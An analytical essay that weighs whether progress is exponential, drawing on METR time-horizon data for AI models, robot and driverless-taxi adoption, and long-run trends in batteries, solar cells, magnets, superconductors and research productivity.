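Progress sped up in 2025, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) offers some evidence against a sudden, very large jump. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, he found that it was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

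The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. For the ECI, Lewis suggests that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) estimates how hard METR's tasks of each length are for AI and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

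This could explain some of the jump in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of under ten minutes, while *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 40 minutes for o1 in December. Much of that increase came in the range where progress is unusually easy. The same explanation predicts slower growth afterwards, but the horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about twelve in February 2026, doubling roughly every hundred days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, the doubling time would have been less than five months.

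Lee rightly warns that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, because the Opus 4.6 estimate is so uncertain. A few tasks can also have a large effect on the results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that, in an earlier version, the range that mattered most for the leading models contained only 14 tasks, mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning. A company might train its models on similar problems simply because its customers want those skills, and solving one or two more of the tasks could then improve its models' results a lot.

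Measurement problems probably exaggerate the speed-up, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the time horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index use different tests. Those tests do overlap in subject, though, and their distortions may be related. AI help with research is also unlikely to explain the speed-up in 2024, when the leading models could finish tasks that take people minutes, not days.

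### How far beyond coding and mathematics?

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noticed a similar pattern in 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and October, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. These gains came largely without bigger training runs.

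The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show what AI can do when a computer can check its work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend more on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models are less capable at such tasks, but not whether they are improving at them more slowly. METR would need to repeat the same tasks with later models to find that out.

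Easy checking alone doesn't seem to explain the speed-up, because a computer can also score WeirdML's answers and progress there did not measurably accelerate. Perhaps models improve fastest on the kinds of work that companies train them for, and companies find it easier to train them where a computer can check the answers. If so, the speed-up could spread as companies find ways to reward good work in other fields.

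Real work inside AI companies is a useful comparison because nobody designed it as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

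Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do. He is right about the level of ability. The best model had reached 17 hours on METR's tasks in April, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at slightly more than half of tasks that take two to four hours.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But at lower success rates, growth looks fast. The agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At a success rate of 23%, the length of the tasks they could do more than doubled in those seven months, which at least matches METR's original trend. Both findings can be true, because the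 80% horizon will grow more slowly if agents improve most on long tasks that they still usually fail. Their success rate nearly tripled on the longer tasks and doubled on the shorter ones. These comparisons assume that researchers gave the agents similar tasks in both months.

### Was there another speed-up in late 2025?

If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, the time horizon will keep growing exponentially at a constant rate. Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the rate may have risen again. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including the scores of three models more capable than any Anthropic had released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up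 to AI help with research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This is the best evidence so far of a second acceleration, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The range is also too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because the trend changes there. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall estimate is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

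Public models show the second speed-up much less clearly. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose at about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and then at about 18 points a year until Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. That faster rate depends on measuring only to June. No public model had beaten the record by 1 September, so the average rate from October 2025 to then was again about 13 or 14 points a year.

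In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with the Mythos model and no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. They may well do so for Anthropic, but one company's internal scores can't show whether the whole field has accelerated.

### Forecasters have also expected too little

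Some well-informed forecasts of AI progress have turned out too low, so the doubts about measurement don't show that people generally overestimate it. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, and she had raised her estimate in case growth had sped up. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low and expected more than 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every 131 days would give about 70 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 89 days would give about 155.

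Some errors were in the other direction. Greenblatt took seriously the possibility of an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, when METR's estimate for GPT-5 was a little over two hours. But Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

Repeated underestimates don't necessarily show that the growth rate is rising. If a horizon rises from one hour to five in a year, someone who expects another four-hour gain will predict nine hours, while steady exponential growth gives 25. Cotra's underestimate is more informative because she was already assuming exponential growth at a faster rate than the long-run trend.

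## Is progress in robotics exponential?

Claims of exponential progress in robotics mix up four quantities: the number of robots installed, their price, their skill on fixed tasks, and the work they can do unsupervised in unfamiliar places. Factory installations have grown by about 7% a year over the past decade, which may be exponential but is not fast. Price data are too sparse to show a trend. Skill has improved very quickly on some tasks, but most of the data cover only a short period. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on unsupervised work, and their weekly rides grew 25-fold in two years before growth slowed.

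### Robots in factories

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use grew by 9% in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Doubling in seven years means average growth of just over 10% a year, so the 2025 figure shows no sign of acceleration.

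New installations are more erratic. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counted 542,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier but 2% below the 2022 record. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* gives 603,000 for 2025, a rise of 11%. Even with that rise, installations have grown by only about 3% a year since 2022. Nearly all of the 2025 increase came from China, which installed almost 60,000 more robots than the year before.

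Ten years of such data can't show whether growth is exponential or linear. The two curves would differ by at most about 6%, and installations swing by more than that in a year. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% growth a year. At that rate installations would double every ten years, whereas AI time horizons on software tasks have recently doubled every few months.

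Installations also depend on things other than the quality of robots. Brazilian carmakers installed about three times as many robots in 2025 as in 2024, probably because of investment by Chinese car companies, according to the IFR. Sales of professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods around warehouses, grew faster in 2025. They rose by 24% to almost 250,000, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), but one year's growth is not enough to establish a trend.

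### Prices

Cheap robots are central to most optimistic forecasts, but public figures include surprisingly little about prices. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing this by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives an average of about $31,000 per robot.

Total value set a record in a year when the number of robots was 2% below its peak, so the average robot cost slightly more than in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. Buyers may have chosen larger or more capable robots, so this doesn't show that robots of the same quality became more expensive. Settling the question would require tracking the price of a robot with fixed abilities over many years, including the cost of installing and programming it. The IFR says easier programming is reducing that cost but doesn't say by how much.

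### A record half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that the previous year's winner took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, so the winning speed more than tripled, from about 8 km/h to 25 km/h.

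The race measures how fast the best robot can run a set course without overheating, running out of power or breaking down. Doing this is a real engineering achievement, and autonomy also improved. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) describes operators guiding the robots throughout the 2025 race, while the 2026 winner navigated by itself. But about 60% of the robots in 2026 still relied on remote control. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that teams could help fallen robots up, and that the winner needed this help after a collision near the finish.

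Two races are too few to show whether progress is exponential. The number of teams also grew from about 20 to more than 100, which by itself would tend to produce a faster winner. It is better to compare the same team's results, and BGR reports that the laboratory that won in 2025 more than halved its own time, which is still a very large gain for one year.

Robot sprinting has also improved quickly. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reported that another Chinese humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Neither record involves using hands, which most paid physical work requires.

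### Driving compared with programming

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers the most direct comparison between physical and intellectual tasks. METR estimated time horizons for science questions, mathematics, programming, computer use and driving. For driving, it used reports from owners of Teslas with Full Self-Driving, software that steers the car while a person supervises. It counted an hour of driving without the person taking over as success at an hour-long task.

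If the chance of a takeover is the same every minute, and takeovers come M minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/M). This equals 50% when t = M × ln 2, or about 0.69M. A car that averages an hour between takeovers therefore has a time horizon of about 42 minutes.

METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in mathematics, programming and science questions doubled every two to six months. Both trends are consistent with exponential growth, but at very different rates. Over five years, doubling every 20 months gives an eightfold improvement, while doubling every four months gives an improvement of about 33,000 times.

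The driving estimate is rough. Owners may turn the software on only where they expect it to work, and METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla. Driving may also be a poor guide to other robots. Still, AI has a similar weakness when it operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. METR estimated that horizons for this work were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming and reasoning, but growing about as fast. On one benchmark, more than three quarters of the failures researchers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the AI had planned the steps correctly.

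### How robots learn

Many current robot-learning models start with a neural network that has already learned from images and text. Engineers then collect demonstrations, often by having a person remotely control a robot as it folds clothes or clears a table. At each moment, the network receives the camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and predicts the next short series of movements. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what the person did. Some developers then let the robot practise, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

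Text and images are plentiful online, but someone has to record most robot demonstrations in real time. Ten operators who each work 40 hours a week produce at most 400 hours of data a week. A robot's errors also build up during a task. If the robot grips a cup slightly too low, the next camera image may not resemble anything in the demonstrations, which makes its next movement less reliable.

A good test therefore uses homes and objects that were not in the training data, and enough trials to give a useful estimate. If a robot succeeds in 9 out of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, it runs from about 82% to 95%. Even 100 trials in one kitchen show little about other kitchens, so the number of homes also matters.

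Standard benchmarks don't yet fill this gap. METR's comparison included RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Researchers use 18 of these tasks for evaluation. METR used the length of each demonstration as its estimate of how long a human would take. But it lacked success rates for individual tasks, so it couldn't check whether longer tasks were harder for the robots.

### What a demonstration video leaves out

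A video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows that the robot did it at least once. It usually doesn't show how many attempts failed, and without that number viewers can't judge how reliable the robot is. If a robot completes a task only 5% of the time and its makers film 50 attempts, they have a 92% chance of recording at least one success.

Remote control also makes robots look more capable than they are. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that humanoid companies release videos of robots handling objects by themselves but use remote operators whenever they demonstrate this live. He adds that the companies' plans for robots in customers' homes all rely on remote operators too. Remote operation can be a sensible way to collect training data, but viewers who don't know about the operator may credit the robot with that person's skill.

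Makers can also prepare the scene. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He describes a 2019 film in which a humanoid carried a parcel from a van to a doorstep, with only three steps to climb and one scooter in the way. He thinks that seven years later robots are not much closer to doing even this reliably.

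### Why small gains in reliability look like leaps

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and one mistake can ruin the job. If a task has ten steps and a robot does each one correctly 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that the robot can't correct them.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
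|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost 0% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Raising the robot's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% cuts its error rate to a fifth, which may take years of work. It also makes the robot's time horizon, the length of the longest task it can complete half the time, about five times as long. If the error rate fell exponentially, the time horizon would therefore grow exponentially. On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, however, the robot would appear to make almost no progress for years and then improve suddenly.

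Robots succeed much more often if they can notice a mistake and try again. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step, allowing it a second attempt at each one raises its success rate over ten steps from about 60% to 97.5%. Retrying works when a sock slips out of the gripper, but not when a glass breaks.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the best long-term record of robots working among the public. The weekly figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Liberal.gr's *Waymo* and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

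| Date | Rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | No clear growth |

Waymo's weekly rides grew exponentially, and very fast, for the first two years. eWeek noted that if this growth continued, Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but the company reached only half that. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million by the end of 2026. It will probably miss that target, since a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million" in mid-November 2026.

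Some of the slowdown may be temporary. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026 after a series of safety incidents. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that rides in California fell in July and August, then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides would double in about 20 months.

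Waymo's growth looks faster when measured in miles driven. FutureSearch estimates that weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter of 2026 and late November. But Hubbard found that miles in California rose by 18% in the third quarter while rides fell by 3%. Almost half of those miles were driven with no passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter.

Waymo compared 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same cities. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data.

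It is harder to say whether the cars are still getting safer. The reduction in injury crashes was also 82% in the updates at 170 million and 220 million miles. Each update includes all the earlier miles, so a recent improvement would change the figure slowly. California's separate count, which includes even minor contact, fell to 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters on record.

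Remote staff can advise a Waymo car that gets stuck, so the cars are not completely unsupervised. In January Brooks wrote that people believed this happened every few miles. Hubbard's figures put it at about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides, though they count only stops and may miss other requests for advice. The rate per mile did not change between the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but this is the rate to track to see whether the cars are becoming more independent.

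Many robots can also need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in a day. The cars sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked junctions. Calculations that treat failures as independent, like the ten-step example, don't account for this.

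Quartz notes that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so they don't show that robots can cope in every environment. Within that limit, the system does transfer to new places. Waymo expanded from five US cities at the end of 2025 to ten by March 2026.

### The optimists and Rodney Brooks

Optimists expect a feedback loop. If many robots share one model, a skill that one robot learns can spread to the others in a software update. Cheaper hardware puts more robots to work, and more robots collect more data, which improves the model. Once robots are reliable enough to be useful, customers pay for the data collection. Waymo's growth from 10,000 to 500,000 weekly rides in under three years suggests that adoption can be very fast after that point. METR thinks that in fields where AI can now replace people for only seconds or minutes, time horizons might grow to days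 or weeks within five years.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. Software is easy to copy between robots. But no public price series shows hardware getting rapidly cheaper, and until robots do enough useful work to cover their costs, most of the data will come from paid operators. At the rate METR measured for Tesla, a time horizon of one minute would grow to only eight minutes in five years.

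Brooks is one of the best-known sceptics, and he has scored his own forecasts every year since 2018. He has built humanoid robots since 1992 and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He has a commercial interest, since his current company makes non-humanoid warehouse robots. The table shows some of his forecasts of the earliest date a technology would arrive.

| Technology | Earliest date, according to Brooks in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
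|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Correct |
| Robot that carries parcels from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | Correct |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration yet, so 2030 may be too early |
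| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but people help the cars |

He marked the first three as correct 18 months early because he sees no chance that they will happen by the end of 2027. Overall, he thinks he was "a little too optimistic".

His record is good but less impressive than this suggests. A forecast that something will not happen before 2028 counts as correct even if it never happens, so these results show that he was not too pessimistic, but they do not show that he can predict when a technology will arrive. The results also depend on his definitions. For the 50-city forecast he now accepts taxis that get remote help, which makes the forecast easier to refute. For the last forecast he still counts remote help against Waymo, although he admits that its San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had described, eight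 years before the date he gave. Most passengers would probably say that forecast was wrong.

The optimists Brooks compares himself with did much worse. He lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that circulated among industry executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

He now predicts that robots in everyday use will remain far less dexterous than people until at least 2036, and that walking humanoids will be unsafe to stand near unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He also dismisses one chief executive's claim that humanoids will be in 10% of US homes by 2030. He cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a comparison. Its total launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex machine. If 100,000 US homes already had a humanoid, reaching 10% of homes at that rate would take about 15 years. It would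 take about three years at the fivefold yearly growth of Waymo's first two years, but Waymo grew that fast with a fleet of no more than about 3,000 cars.

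## How fast has materials science advanced over the long run?

Some records of materials performance go back more than a century, so they make a better baseline than any records for robots or language models. In several well-known series, material properties have improved by about 2% to 5% a year on average, often in jumps separated by long pauses. The prices of batteries and solar panels have fallen by 10% to 15% a year.

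### Six series

| Series | Start | End | Average change per year | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery pack price per kilowatt-hour, after inflation | About $1,500 (2010) | $117 (2026) | −15% | Fairly steady |
| Solar panel price, as an index | 100 (1980) | About 3 (2013) | −10% | Fairly steady |
| Energy per kilogram of lithium-ion cell | About 80 watt-hours (1991) | 250–300 watt-hours (2025) | 3–4% | Gradual |
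| Record efficiency of a silicon solar cell | 6% (1954) | Nearly 28% (2025) | 2% | Slowing near a limit |
| Energy product of the strongest permanent magnet | About 8 kJ/m³ (1917) | About 470 kJ/m³ (2006) | 5% | Jumps, now near a limit |
| Highest superconducting temperature at normal pressure | 4.2 K (1911) | 151 K (2026) | 3% | Jumps |

All six quantities have true zeros, so the percentages are meaningful. But the series are not a representative sample of materials, since people track them partly because they improved. Ordinary concrete would probably show much less improvement.

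Battery packs now cost 92% less than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). At that average rate, the price halves in just under four and a half years. It rose by 5% in 2026, only the second increase since the series began. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the increase to trade disruptions and soaring demand for energy storage. Neither cause involves battery chemistry, so a year or two of price data is a poor measure of progress in materials.

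Silicon solar cells are close to a physical limit. Their record efficiency rose by about 3% a year from 1954 to 1999, when it reached 25%, but by only about 0.4% a year after that. A single silicon cell can't convert more than about 29% of sunlight, mainly because some of the light passes through and some carries more energy than the cell can use. Researchers have exceeded 34% by adding a layer of a second material that captures other colours.

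Permanent magnets have improved mostly through new families of materials. The usual measure of their strength is the energy product, which indicates how much magnetic energy a given volume can supply. Magnet steels gave way to aluminium–nickel–cobalt alloys in the 1930s, then to samarium–cobalt in the 1960s and neodymium–iron–boron in the 1980s. About twenty years ago, the best neodymium magnets reached more than 90% of that compound's theoretical maximum energy product, so a large improvement would require a new compound.

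### Superconductors

The superconducting record has advanced the least regularly of the six. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) list its main steps and add a new one in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–1974 | 4.2 K | 23.2 K | 2.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 23.2 K | 93 K | 11% |
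| 1987–1993 | 93 K | 133 K | 6% |
| 1993–2026 | 133 K | 151 K | 0.4% |

A forecaster in 1993 could have fitted an exponential to the first and last records and found growth of 4.3% a year. That curve would have reached about 534 K (260 °C) by 2026. A straight line through the same two points would have reached 185 K, which is also too high.

The new record comes from the same compound as the old one, a copper oxide containing mercury. Researchers already knew that pressure raises the temperature at which it superconducts. Deng and colleagues squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across at 100,000 to 300,000 atmospheres, cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. The crystals kept most of the increase in temperature. The best one began to lose its resistance at 151 K, compared with 133 K for the untreated compound.

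The improved state is fragile. One treated sample's transition temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature. Another sample kept its improvement for at least three days at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The result shows that the 1993 record was not a physical limit, and the method may work on other materials. But nobody can yet make a cable this way, so in practice the plateau continues.

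### Why prices fall faster than properties improve

The price of storing energy depends on how much a battery costs per kilogram and how much energy each kilogram holds:

price per kilowatt-hour = price per kilogram / kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

If the energy per kilogram rises by 4% a year while the price per kilowatt-hour falls by 15%, the price per kilogram falls by about 12% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in energy per kilogram accounts for about a quarter of the fall in price per kilowatt-hour, and cheaper production accounts for the rest.

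Production gets cheaper as factories grow, waste less material and run faster. These gains can continue for decades, because a battery's price usually starts far above the cost of its raw materials. A property such as efficiency has much less room to improve. If a solar cell already converts 25% of sunlight and can't exceed 29%, its output can rise by only 16%, but its price could still halve several times.

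Some of the fall in price is also due to materials science. Many battery makers have replaced nickel and cobalt with iron phosphate, which costs less but stores less energy per kilogram. This is a useful advance, but it lowers the average energy per kilogram, so that measure understates progress in battery materials. Price overstates that progress because factors other than materials have also made batteries cheaper.

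Christopher Magee, an MIT engineer and co-author of the patent study described earlier, drew a similar distinction in a 2010 lecture, *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*. He separated figures of merit, such as efficiency, from trade-off metrics, which set performance against a constraint such as cost or volume. Among 31 trade-off metrics and 14 broader ones of the same type, he found only three cases of a limit. Most grew exponentially for long periods, at rates from 2% a year or less to more than 40%. He thought that figures of merit probably reach limits more often and that efficiencies can follow S-curves.

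The rates varied widely. Magee estimated that batteries improved by 4% a year, which means doubling in about 18 years, and information transmission by 35% a year, which means doubling in a little over two years.

### How much of technical progress comes from materials?

Better materials can also speed up another technology far more than their own properties would suggest. Magee (2009), in an earlier report with the same title as the lecture, tried to measure how much of the progress in computing came from materials and the processes for working them. His method compares a measure of overall performance with a measure closer to the materials themselves:

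- The computing power that a dollar buys grew by about 50% a year from 1965 to 2005.
- The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 42% a year. Magee therefore credited chips with 42/50, or 84%, of the progress.
- Some of the improvement in chips came from cleverer device design. According to Gordon Moore, whom Moore's law is named after, this contributed about four doublings, all before 1973. Magee counted them as 8% a year over the whole period.
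- Subtracting 8 from 42 leaves 34% a year, or about two thirds of the total.

Annual percentages don't strictly add up, but this makes little difference here. The same calculation with logarithms gives about 70%.

Magee's broad definition of materials matters more. He started from a list of the skills a company needs to make chips, which included silane chemistry, slicing wafers and keeping the production environment clean. He treated everything on the list except device design as materials or process innovation. Much of this is manufacturing engineering, so counting only new substances would give a far lower share. The method also gives materials all the credit for gains that may have needed several advances at once.

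Magee's other estimates are more speculative because he had no separate measures of progress in materials to compare with overall progress, as he had for chips. He thought materials and processes contributed at least 20% of progress in every area he examined, and possibly 80% or more in energy storage. He also thought their share had grown over the previous few decades.

If materials contribute 80% of the progress in batteries, and batteries improve by only 4% a year, then materials contribute about 3% a year, compared with 34% in computing. Materials are at least as important in batteries as in computing, so their importance can't explain the difference. Magee suggests that size is one reason. Information takes up no particular amount of space, so engineers could keep making transistors smaller and fitting more of them on a chip. Wind turbines improve as they get bigger, but nobody can build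 one 10 km high. He also points out that engineers can test the parts of some technologies separately, which makes each round of improvement faster. Testing parts separately is usually harder for machines that handle power than for those that handle information.

### What is a new compound worth?

Records of new chemical substances go back further than records of battery prices. *Exploration of the chemical space and its three historical regimes* (Llanos, Leal and colleagues, 2019) found that the yearly output of new compounds grew by 4.4% a year from 1800 to 2015. This is the doubling every 16 years mentioned earlier, and the World Wars did not change the long-run trend. The paper divides the period into proto-organic, organic and organometallic regimes, named after the chemistry that characterised them. Yearly output became steadier from each regime to the next.

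The growth in new compounds is probably the longest exponential trend in this area of science, but the number of new compounds is a poor measure of progress. Llanos and colleagues found that most new compounds belong to a restricted set of chemical compositions. Chemists also repeatedly use a few familiar ingredients, such as acetic anhydride and methyl iodide, which *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* calls "toolkit compounds". A chemist can make a hundred new compounds from a single idea by attaching the same small group of atoms to a hundred molecules.

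Most of these compounds are also organic molecules that nobody intended to use in batteries, magnets or superconductors. At the average rate, the yearly number of new compounds would have multiplied by about 2.6 between 1993 and 2015, a period in which the superconducting record did not change.

Counting the underlying structures would be better, because minor variations on one structure would not each count as an innovation. In 2019, researchers at CAS, which maintains a large registry of chemical substances, studied the frameworks of organic molecules and concluded that structural innovation was accelerating. This is evidence that chemists don't only produce variations on old molecules, but it doesn't show whether the new frameworks are useful. For materials, the best unit may be a compound that someone has put into a product.

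### More researchers for the same growth

Steady growth can hide a large increase in the effort behind it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whose work on transistors and corn came up earlier, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the number of researchers working on transistors, again adjusted for wages, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because transistor density grew at a steady rate, this means that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The total fall depends on which companies' spending is counted. It ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under their narrower and broader definitions for the whole industry, and is about 350-fold for Intel alone.

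They found a similar decline almost everywhere they looked.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 years |
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21 years, or no decline |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |

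None of their cases is a battery, magnet or alloy. Transistors are the closest, and Magee estimates that most of the progress in chips came from materials and processes.

Bloom and colleagues also estimated how quickly improvement gets harder as a technology advances. They used the equation

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S,

where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how fast research productivity falls as A rises. For transistors β is 0.2, and for the whole economy it is 3.4. This is a huge difference. Transistor density could rise 32-fold before research productivity halved, whereas in the whole economy a 23% rise in productivity was enough.

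If research effort stays constant, this becomes Ord's equation with r = 1 − β. For transistors r is 0.8, so growth would be faster than linear but slower than exponential. If companies had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, the formula implies that density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, whereas doubling every two years gives an increase of about 3 million-fold. The exponential growth described by Moore's law therefore depended on exponential growth in research effort, even though chips were an unusually favourable case.

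### Is this surprising?

Bloom and colleagues compare the percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers, which some people think is unfair. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports Webb's answer that a constant number of discoveries a year should produce a constant percentage growth rate, because each discovery increases the number of transistors by a percentage. For example, if a new material makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension, 5% more will fit along it whether the chip holds a hundred or a million.

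The essay accepts the data but argues that we should always have expected exponentially growing effort to produce constant progress. Economic growth was about 2% a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has since risen about 25-fold. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be about 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. The essay finds the same pattern in sport, where the number of annual marathons rose from two in 1900 to over 800, but the record did not improve any faster.

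This is a good argument against treating the decline as a sign that universities have recently gone wrong. The essay's author admits that it doesn't explain why returns diminish, but favours the view that people make the easiest discoveries first. The argument also doesn't refute Bloom and colleagues' main result. If a field stopped adding researchers, its growth would probably slow, whether or not the pattern is surprising.

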